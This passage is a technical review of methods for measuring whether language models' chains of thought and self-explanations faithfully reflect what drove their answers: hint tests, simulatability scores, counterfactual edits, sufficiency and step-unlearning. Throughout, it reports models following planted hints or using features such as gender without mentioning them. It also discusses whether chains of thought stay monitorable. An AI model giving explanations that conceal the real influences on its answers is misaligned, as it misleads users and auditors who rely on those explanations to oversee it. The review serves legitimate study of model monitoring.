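Users often see only a model's final reply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words connected with the hint. Young used nearly the same data, 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor who reads only replies would therefore miss most of the mentions.

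The gap between reasoning and reply varies greatly between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained a word connected with the hint, but none of the 819 replies did. For Qwen3.5-27B, such a word appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply in 19.6% of cases. The professor's opinion, which scored low when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, scores high here, with a mention in both texts 58.8% of the time. This fits the disputed explanations described above, because an explanation can mention the professor and still present the answer as worked out independently.

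The paper's title claims more than a word search can show. The list of search words includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint. The reasoning is also usually much longer than the reply, so it is more likely to contain any given word. In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress any mention of it in their replies. But a model that has learned to write short replies would also leave out most of its reasoning, including the hint. Showing suppression would require evidence that replies omit hints more often than other considerations of similar importance.

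### Hints that the model ignored

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In the main experiment, which gave the models no special instructions, 20.7% of 1,908 responses mentioned the hint. Mehta ran 9,154 trials in total on 11 models in December 2025, and all the hints pointed to wrong answers.

This figure is not comparable with Young's because Mehta divides by all the trials with a hint, whether or not the model followed it. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag in the question marked a wrong option as verified. It chose "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. The tag had no apparent effect on the answer, so there was no influence to report. Across the three versions of the main experiment, the models followed the hint in 1,281 trials and mentioned it in 899 of those, or 70%. The rate is probably lower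 in ordinary use, since in about a third of the trials the instructions told the model to look for hints and report them.

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* does penalize models for not mentioning hints they ignored. In 67–76% of the paper's cases, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint, and many did not mention the hint in those cases either. A monitor might well want to know about every attempt to influence a model, but this is a broader requirement than completeness. A hint could also have made the model less confident without changing its answer, and comparing the two answers once would not show this.

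Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of the trials without special instructions, the model confirmed having noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that the model had deliberately left the hint out of its explanation, but the evidence does not support this. The follow-up came in the same conversation, so the model could presumably still read the hint when it answered. Mehta also notes that the question may have prompted the model to say yes. His counts are hard to reconcile too. He lists 317 trials in which the model followed the hint and denied it when asked, but his confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials. Perhaps the 317 are denials that the hint had influenced the model, rather than denials that the model had noticed it.

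When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, the rate of mention in the main experiment rose to 100%. But he also counted reports of hints in 68.2% of trials on questions that contained none. Some of these may be false positives, because his word search looks for "hint" among other terms and would count "I see no hints". He did not check the results by hand. In another experiment, accuracy was lower with the instruction than without it (27.7% versus 43.6%), and the share of hinted answers was higher (53.2% versus 29.5%). Some of this difference may come from the questions, which Mehta did not match across conditions. Simply telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no reliable difference.

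### Changing the question itself

A planted hint resembles some real influences, such as a user's stated opinion, but most questions contain nothing like a leaked answer key. Other tests therefore alter the content of the question. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) does this by inserting words. In a question about a glass that fell, for example, a researcher might insert "plastic" before "glass". If the model then stops predicting that the glass broke, its explanation should mention the plastic.

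To catch explanations that pass by listing every word, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) measures how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities, then checks whether explanations mention words with large effects more often than words with small ones. If "plastic" shifts the probabilities a lot and "blue" barely shifts them, a good explanation would mention "plastic" but not "blue". Mentioning every inserted word doesn't improve a model's score, because it treats large and small effects alike. The method can also use cases where the answer stays the same, which the hint test discards.

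*Walk the Talk?* (2025) edits whole concepts. A second language model identifies the concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom, and rewrites the question with one of them changed. The researchers estimate how strongly each concept affects the answers and compare this with how often the explanations present it as a reason. This method comes closer to what an auditor needs, since it can reveal that answers depend on gender while the explanations give other reasons. But it depends more on the quality of the edits, because a rewritten question may differ from the original in more than the intended concept.

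*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studies models' reasoning without planting anything to sway their answers. One part of the study looks for clearly illogical steps that a model presents as sound reasoning. It also tests whether models can recognise these errors when they grade their own work in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 of the solutions in which people had confirmed such an error, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. Because a grader that flags most solutions will tend to flag the bad ones too, this is only weak evidence that the model had detected the errors when it wrote the solutions.

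### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes the main objection to the hint test. It argues that every readable explanation has to leave things out, and that the test treats such omissions as unfaithfulness when what the explanation includes may be correct.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. On three sets of questions, three small models failed to acknowledge the hint in roughly 80% or more of the answers they switched, whichever hint they received. The researchers then gave these explanations two other tests, one that replaces the chain of thought with dots and one that trains the model to forget individual steps. In some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed another test. But the results varied widely. When dots replaced the chain of thought,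 about 60% passed in one setting and none passed in several others.

These other tests measure whether the answer depends on the explanation, not whether the explanation is complete. A model might see the professor's opinion, write a bad argument for B and then rely on that argument. It would pass the test with the dots, but a reader still wouldn't know why it had argued for B. The forgetting test is also easy to pass, since only one step of the explanation has to matter. The results do show that an omission is no reason to dismiss the whole chain of thought as irrelevant to the answer, but the omission could still be harmful.

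Zaman and Srivastava's second argument uses a measure they call faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. They generate 128 responses to each question and keep the n responses that choose the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. They average the result over the questions. Suppose 10 responses choose the hinted option and 2 of them mention the hint. One explanation drawn at random mentions it with probability 0.2, but among four there is at least one mention with probability 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67.

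When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@k for gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. In most models, it hardly rose as k increased when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they cite the difference between hints as evidence that the rise isn't just luck.

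But faithful@k rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time, whatever the reason. On one set of questions, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor in about 17% of its switched answers. If every response had that chance, at least one of 16 would mention the professor about 95% of the time. The model mentioned the metadata in only 10 of 2,282 switched answers, and at that rate at least one of 16 responses would mention it about 7% of the time. Different base rates are therefore enough to produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one. The measure shows that a model can mention the professor, which is useful to an auditor who can generate many responses. A user who reads one explanation still has only the low k = 1 chance of seeing the professor mentioned.

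Their third argument is stronger. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that the model had written after seeing a hint, kept those that did not mention the hint, and placed them after the original question without the hint. In most settings, this alone made the model more likely to choose the hinted option. So a hint can affect the answer by changing the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought does not mention it. In some examples the reasoning contained new factual errors, and in another it misread an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing must block. A careful reader could find and correct the bad step, but would not learn that the hint had led to it.

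All of these results depend on a judge that did poorly when Zaman and Srivastava compared it with their own labels for 100 explanations. It found only 31% of the explanations that acknowledged the hint, and only 36% of the explanations it picked out were correct picks. They repeated the two other tests on explanations without any words from the hint, and the overall pattern stayed the same. That makes the comparison between tests more credible, but exactly how often explanations mention the hint remains uncertain.

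### Clues that need working out

The evaluation organisation METR argued in August 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative despite such omissions. Its researchers gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, then tested whether an automatic monitor could detect when they used one. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), if a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect it.

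This makes sense because using a difficult clue takes intermediate results, and a model that cannot compute them all at once has to write them down. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found something similar in mathematics. When the hint was a correct equation, models acknowledged it more than 80% of the time on two sets of problems, but they often used simple hints without mentioning them. When hints were wrong, the more complex ones also misled models more.

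METR's argument is reassuring about detecting complicated misbehaviour, such as a plan with many steps, but much less so about detecting bias. A model can follow a professor's opinion or react to a patient's gender without reasoning in writing, so its text may show no sign of either.

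## Whether explanations help predict the model's other answers

The hint test works only if the model follows the hint. In a post about their paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that the newest models no longer do, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first claim doesn't hold for models in general. The open-weight models Young tested still followed hints often, and in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers with one set of hints. But simulatability can be tested without hints, which most real questions don't contain.

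Suppose a model predicts that a 65-year-old patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. If the explanation is right, the model should be less likely to predict heart disease for a similar patient aged 45. Researchers test this by showing an observer, usually another language model, the first patient's details and the model's answer. The observer then guesses the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If explanations reflect what the model's answers depend on, the observer should guess more accurately with them.

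### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Let A₀ be the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain, A₁ − A₀, by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means that observers did worse with the explanations. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, which gives an NSG of about 34.7% (9.55 / 27.50), as reported. The measure becomes unstable when the observer is nearly always right without explanations. At a baseline of 98%, a one-point change in accuracy with explanations changes the NSG by 50 points.

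The result also depends on the follow-up question. In an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so the observer has to guess what weight the model would give for one.

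To avoid this, the researchers took both questions from existing tables of data. They used seven datasets. Three were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. Three others covered employees leaving their jobs, incomes in the 1994 US census and responses to a bank's marketing, and the last consisted of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The researchers turned each row into a short description and, except for the dilemmas, paired it with another real row that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Random edits can produce medically impossible patients, but this is much less likely with real rows.

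### Results for 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models from five families. Five models, including four of the 18, served as observers. On average, every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows ten of the models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

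| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
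| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Size helps only up to a point. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with size across all six sizes. But the best Gemma 3 model had 4 billion parameters, outperforming the 27-billion-parameter version, and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%) beat both Haiku and Opus. Having models reason more before answering made little difference. Other studies found conflicting results on size. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models by inserting words and found that faithfulness improved with size, whereas Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before special training.

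The NSG also varied widely between topics, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made prediction worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. The researchers estimated that an observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. For both models, the NSG with the model's own explanations was less than half of that.

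### When explanations mislead

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. One such explanation was for a dilemma in which four men die if a car drives straight on and four women die if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died both times. The explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

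The label is too strong for some cases. The definition doesn't require that any observer would have predicted correctly without the explanation, so it includes cases that were just hard to predict. The 6% to 15% in the table is therefore an upper limit on how often explanations misled all five observers. It excludes explanations that misled only three or four of them.

The researchers also checked which changes to a description were associated with highly misleading explanations. In the income data, changes to education and occupation were, but changes to sex, race or age were not. They conclude that models mostly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words and are not concealing social bias. This is weak evidence about bias, because a model that used sex in only a few decisions and never mentioned it might produce too few errors for the comparison to detect.

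### A model's own explanation or another's

An explanation may help an observer predict the model's other answers merely because it contains sensible reasoning about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If models have information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, their own explanations should help more than the replacements.

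They did, but not by much:

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so only about a tenth is specific to the model explaining itself. The rest may still be relevant to how the model decides, because models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria for heart disease. One model's account of its criteria would then be roughly true of the others too.

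In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time in the job, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The models disagreed on the follow-up question, which described someone with more education and a longer time in the job. All five observers predicted the target model's answer correctly when given its own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

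The advantage could come partly from models having read their own reasoning before they wrote the explanation. This can't explain all of it, because the Gemma 3 models do not reason at length and still had a small advantage. GPT-5.2 also had an advantage of 8.9 points with reasoning switched off, though the margin of error was wide. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe some of their own processing, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour in training.

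The gain also depends on the observer. Without explanations, observers wrongly expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest observers, which made this mistake least, gained about 5 points in accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12. By the formula above, explanations removed about a quarter of the strong observers' errors and about a third of the weaker ones'. Part of the measured gain therefore reflects how poorly the observer guesses without explanations.

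*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge. Explanations raised a weak judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points but a stronger judge's by only about 15. People also predicted better with explanations. They saw 50 questions with seven follow-ups each and had to guess what a "robot" would answer, not what was true. How much explanations helped varied with how the researchers had changed the question, so a single figure for their usefulness means little without the follow-up questions used to measure it.

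Studies disagree on whether a chain of thought helps an observer more than a post-hoc explanation:

- In the study with yes-or-no questions, the two did about equally well.
- Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used pairs of questions about the same encyclopedia passage. Chains of thought raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for post-hoc explanations.
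- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave in their replies helped more than their reasoning. The reasoning was over five times as long, which may have buried the relevant parts.

The large gains with encyclopedia passages probably have little to do with self-knowledge. When Hong and Roth had the judge use one model's chain of thought to predict a different model's answer, Llama-3-8B's chains of thought still produced a gain of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when the judge predicted Llama-3-8B's own answers. In one of their examples, the model writes in its chain of thought that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which helps anyone answer the follow-up question of when that office was founded.

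### Editing the input so that the answer flips

A model can show its reasons by changing the input instead of describing them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, a 2024 paper by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, gives the example of a model that rejects a job applicant. The researcher asks the model to edit the résumé so that it would recommend the applicant, then submits the edited résumé in a new session, where the model can't see that it was asked for a change. The edit passes if the model now recommends the applicant.

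Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models, with film reviews to classify as positive or negative and with sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the answer. The flip rate is the share of edits that did reverse it. With the plainest of their three instructions, six of the models had these flip rates:

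| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling of size went with an average rise of about 12 points. As with simulatability, small models do badly and the gains from size eventually level off. On film reviews, LLaMA-3's flip rate rose only 2.5 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is more than three doublings.

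Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the words responsible for their answer before editing. The edits then overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. The results don't support the researchers' claim that this instruction lowers faithfulness, because flip rates were higher than with the plain instruction in 11 of 20 settings and slightly higher on average. Their more cautious claim, that the instruction does not consistently improve faithfulness, is correct.

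A high flip rate is limited evidence that a model understands its own decisions, because the model can achieve one just by knowing how people write positive reviews. In the researchers' example, a model changes "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable", an edit that would change almost any classifier's answer. A low rate is ambiguous too, because a small model that calls nearly every review positive will score low however well it edits.

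A small edit that changes a model's answer is more informative than a large one. If a model predicts heart disease for patients over 58, changing a patient's age from 65 to 20 changes the answer but reveals little about the cutoff, whereas changing it to 57 would locate the cutoff almost exactly. *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models usually produced edits that changed the answer but were far larger than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, the models usually changed too little to alter the answer. Harry Mayne was first author of both this paper and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, so their contrasting results are unlikely to reflect a general bias for or against self-explanations.

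Other work from 2025 is also discouraging. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* reports that models' answers often did not match their own edits, and *Mind the Gap* reports that edits did not always change the answer. The high flip rates for large models are compatible with the finding about minimal edits. Qwen-2.5 72B reversed its answer on 94% of film reviews, but it changed roughly 22% of the text to do so. Models may therefore be able to make edits that change their answers without being able to find the smallest such edit.

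### When an explanation is sufficient

An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's answer. With a display that highlights words, a researcher can keep the highlighted words, vary the rest and see whether the answer stays the same. Free text is harder, because it does not divide the input into parts to keep and parts to vary. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, instead consider other inputs that could have received the same explanation. If x is the original input, e the explanation and y an answer, the condition is roughly

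p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) · p(x′ | e),

where the sum runs over the alternative inputs x′. The model's answer to the original should be as likely as its average over the inputs that fit the explanation.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model predicts that a glass survived a fall and explains that it landed on something soft. If the alternatives are glasses that fall from tables onto pillows, rugs and beds, the model will probably give the same answer for nearly all of them, so the explanation is sufficient. If they include glasses that fall from a tenth-floor window onto a lawn, the model will often predict that the glass broke, so the same explanation is insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless the model gives the same answer to every input that fits an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and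 insufficient for another.

In SCSuff, a measure by Nguyen and colleagues, the model answers a question, explains its answer, then writes and answers new inputs that would fit the explanation. The researchers compare these answers with the original one. They note in their slides that this setting is favourable because the model itself determines what its explanation covers. Explanations were still generally insufficient, and sufficiency was only weakly related to model size and accuracy. SCSuff agreed with tests that plant a known influence, where such tests apply. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activity, which therefore contains some information about whether the explanation is sufficient.

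This is compatible with the positive results on simulatability. In that test, an observer sees the original question and answer as well as the explanation, and any improvement in the observer's predictions counts. Sufficiency is a much stricter standard because the explanation alone has to determine the answer. People's explanations would often fail it too. Someone explaining that a glass didn't break because it landed on a pillow would not usually add that it hadn't fallen from a great height.

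*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) makes the task easier by asking models to name their top three factors from a fixed list. To measure how sufficient a factor is, the researchers keep it, change the other information and count how often the answer stays the same. The models' rankings agreed only partly with these measurements, and the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest. An auditor could treat the named factors as candidates to check, but a factor missing from the list may still have been important.

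### Prediction without a description of the process

The main objection to all these tests is that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the process behind it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a self-explanation is an output like any other, with no special authority about the answer it accompanies. The predictive advantage of models' own explanations is evidence against the strongest form of this view, but it is small enough that the view is mostly right as a warning to users.

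Measuring how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions, and not just how accurate those predictions are, removes one version of the problem. Claude's false account of carrying digits gets no credit, because an observer could predict Claude's next sum without the account.

A false explanation can still help an observer predict the model's answers if the factor it names correlates with the one the model uses. Suppose a model decides by age but says it decided by cholesterol. When a follow-up patient is both younger and lower in cholesterol, the observer will predict the change correctly for the wrong reason. A patient who differs only in cholesterol would expose the mistake. The choice of follow-up questions therefore matters here for the same reason it does for sufficiency, and the natural variation that makes real data attractive can also let false explanations go undetected.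 Researchers could report results separately for cases where only the named factor changed and cases where only other factors changed.

For some purposes, a good prediction is enough. A bank that wants to know whether its model would treat a woman differently from an otherwise identical man needs only the model's answers, which it can get by asking. An account of how the model reaches its answers is more valuable for inputs unlike any that have been tested, but the evidence is weaker for those inputs. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed follow-up questions to differ in more features, from one to three to five. They also tested only questions on which the models had no clear reason to misreport their criteria, so their results don't show whether explanations would help predict a model that had such a reason.

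## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

An observer can predict a model's answers well without knowing whether the model used the text it wrote. Researchers test whether it did by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

### Four ways to change a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four changes to a model's chain of thought that later studies still use. Their main model had 175 billion parameters, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. In one of their questions, 30% of the members of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all members who have at least four, and it correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%.

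- The researchers cut the chain short after some sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is already the same as with the full chain, the remaining sentences did not change it.
- They have another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continues from there. In the television question, 24% became 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
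- They have another model, which cannot see the question, reword the beginning of the chain. This tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss.
- They replace the whole chain with dots. This tests whether the model benefits only from the extra computation it can do while it produces more text.

Rewording the chain of thought barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over having no chain. So neither a hidden code in the wording nor extra computation explains why this model did better with a chain of thought. In their later test of dependence, Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots because they had found repeated dots less reliable.

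### Turning answers into a score

Suppose the chain for the television question has four sentences. The model answers 24% with no chain or only the first sentence, and 7.2% after two, three or four sentences. Scoring each answer 1 if it matches the final answer and 0 if it doesn't gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

Lanham and colleagues plot such matches against the share of the chain that the model has read, and measure the area above the curve. If mₖ is the match after k of n sentences and straight lines join the points, then

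score = 1 − Σₖ (mₖ₋₁ + mₖ) / 2n,

where k runs from 1 to n. Here the sum is 5/8, so the score is 0.375. A model that answered 7.2% from the start would score 0. One that reached 7.2% only after the last sentence would score 0.875. For a whole set of questions, the curve shows the share of chains that match at each point.

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) instead looks for a sentence after which the rest of the chain makes no difference. In the example this is the second sentence, so half the chain influenced the answer. This measure is easier to interpret for a single case, but a lucky guess can distort it. If the model answered 7.2% after one sentence, 24% after two and 7.2% again after three, the rule would treat everything after the first sentence as making no difference, although the second sentence changed the answer.

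The scores that Lanham and colleagues found varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Gain from chain (points) | Score, cut short | Score, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
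| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The lowest scores are partly a result of high accuracy. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without written steps, its answers must match in at least 92% of cases. On such questions, the test can show that the model did not need the steps, but it can hardly show whether the model used them.

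### Why an answer can survive a damaged step

A model may write a mistake into its chain and then correct it. It can also correct a mistake that the test inserts, because it writes the rest of the chain itself. If it returns to 24% in the next sentence, it reaches 7.2% again, and the test counts the chain as unused even though the model detected the error in it.

The model may also reach the answer by a second valid route, as with the square root of 144. Multiple-choice options can hide an error's effect too. In the television question, the model calculated 6%, and the nearest option was 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had chosen that option, the test would not have shown that it had followed the error to the end of its calculation.

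A model may also follow a mistake inserted into its written steps simply because it is in the text, even if the model reached its original answer without relying on those steps. The change in its answer then shows how the model responds to text it is given, but not how it reached the original answer.

After putting an error into one step of the model's reasoning, researchers can check the text it writes next for corrections, or cut the chain right after that step so that the model can't write one. The model might still correct the error without writing anything, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step had no influence.

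### Making the model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from the chain of thought doesn't remove the knowledge behind it from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore change the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). If a chain about the glass contained the step "a pillow is soft", they would train the model to make that sentence less probable, then ask about the glass again and have the model answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model had used the information in that step.

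They train on one step at a time and only on its content words, because otherwise the models tended to forget how to write reasoning at all. In their experiments, the probability of the targeted steps fell by 19% to 72% on average, while scores on a general knowledge test, used to check for side effects, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The researchers tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Forgetting at least one step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains, depending on the model and question set. This share was higher than with inserted mistakes in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC Challenge, for example, it was 40%, compared with 16% for inserted mistakes.

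Some of these changes are probably accidents. Making the model forget a step also changed 0.5% to 5% of its answers to other questions from the same set. If the rate is 3% and a chain has five steps, about 14% of chains would pass by chance. That is too few to explain most of the results, but enough to make the lowest ones doubtful. Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when the forgetting was stronger (a correlation of 0.94), and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But stronger forgetting could also do more unintended damage, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

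The experiment covers only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Removing the chain would therefore change none of these answers, and the chains would count as unnecessary in a test of the text. Yet the knowledge in them often mattered to the answers, so the chains could be partly accurate reports even though the answers did not depend on the written words.

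Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons why a model may keep its answer after being trained to forget a reasoning step: the training failed to remove the knowledge, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the step was not a true reason for it. They therefore treat their figures as a lower limit on faithfulness. They also asked people to rate how well each step supported the answer. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of forgetting the step, so a user who edits the most convincing step may well be editing one that has little effect on the answer.

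### When the answer settles

The written steps may affect the answer at first and stop mattering later. To find when this happens, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning. The first cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. The second uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. The third uses a monitor, a separate language model, to check from the text alone whether the reasoning has reached an answer.

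They applied these to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, but the monitor became accurate only later in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. They measured this difference as the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise as the reasoning continues. A gap near zero means that the text and the internal activity reveal the answer at about the same pace. The gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

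When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer for Python 2, then switched around when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

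"Performative" may be too harsh, because checking an answer can be useful even when the model is already confident in it. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence, they cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text was unnecessary for the answer, but the small loss in accuracy suggests that checking sometimes helped.

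Boppana and colleagues also counted passages where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These passages were about twice as common per step in the less confident responses (0.045 compared with 0.020), which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. But they also occurred in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and they did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

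Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence in each chain of reasoning that contributes most. They cut the chain after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped once, with the largest increase typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary.

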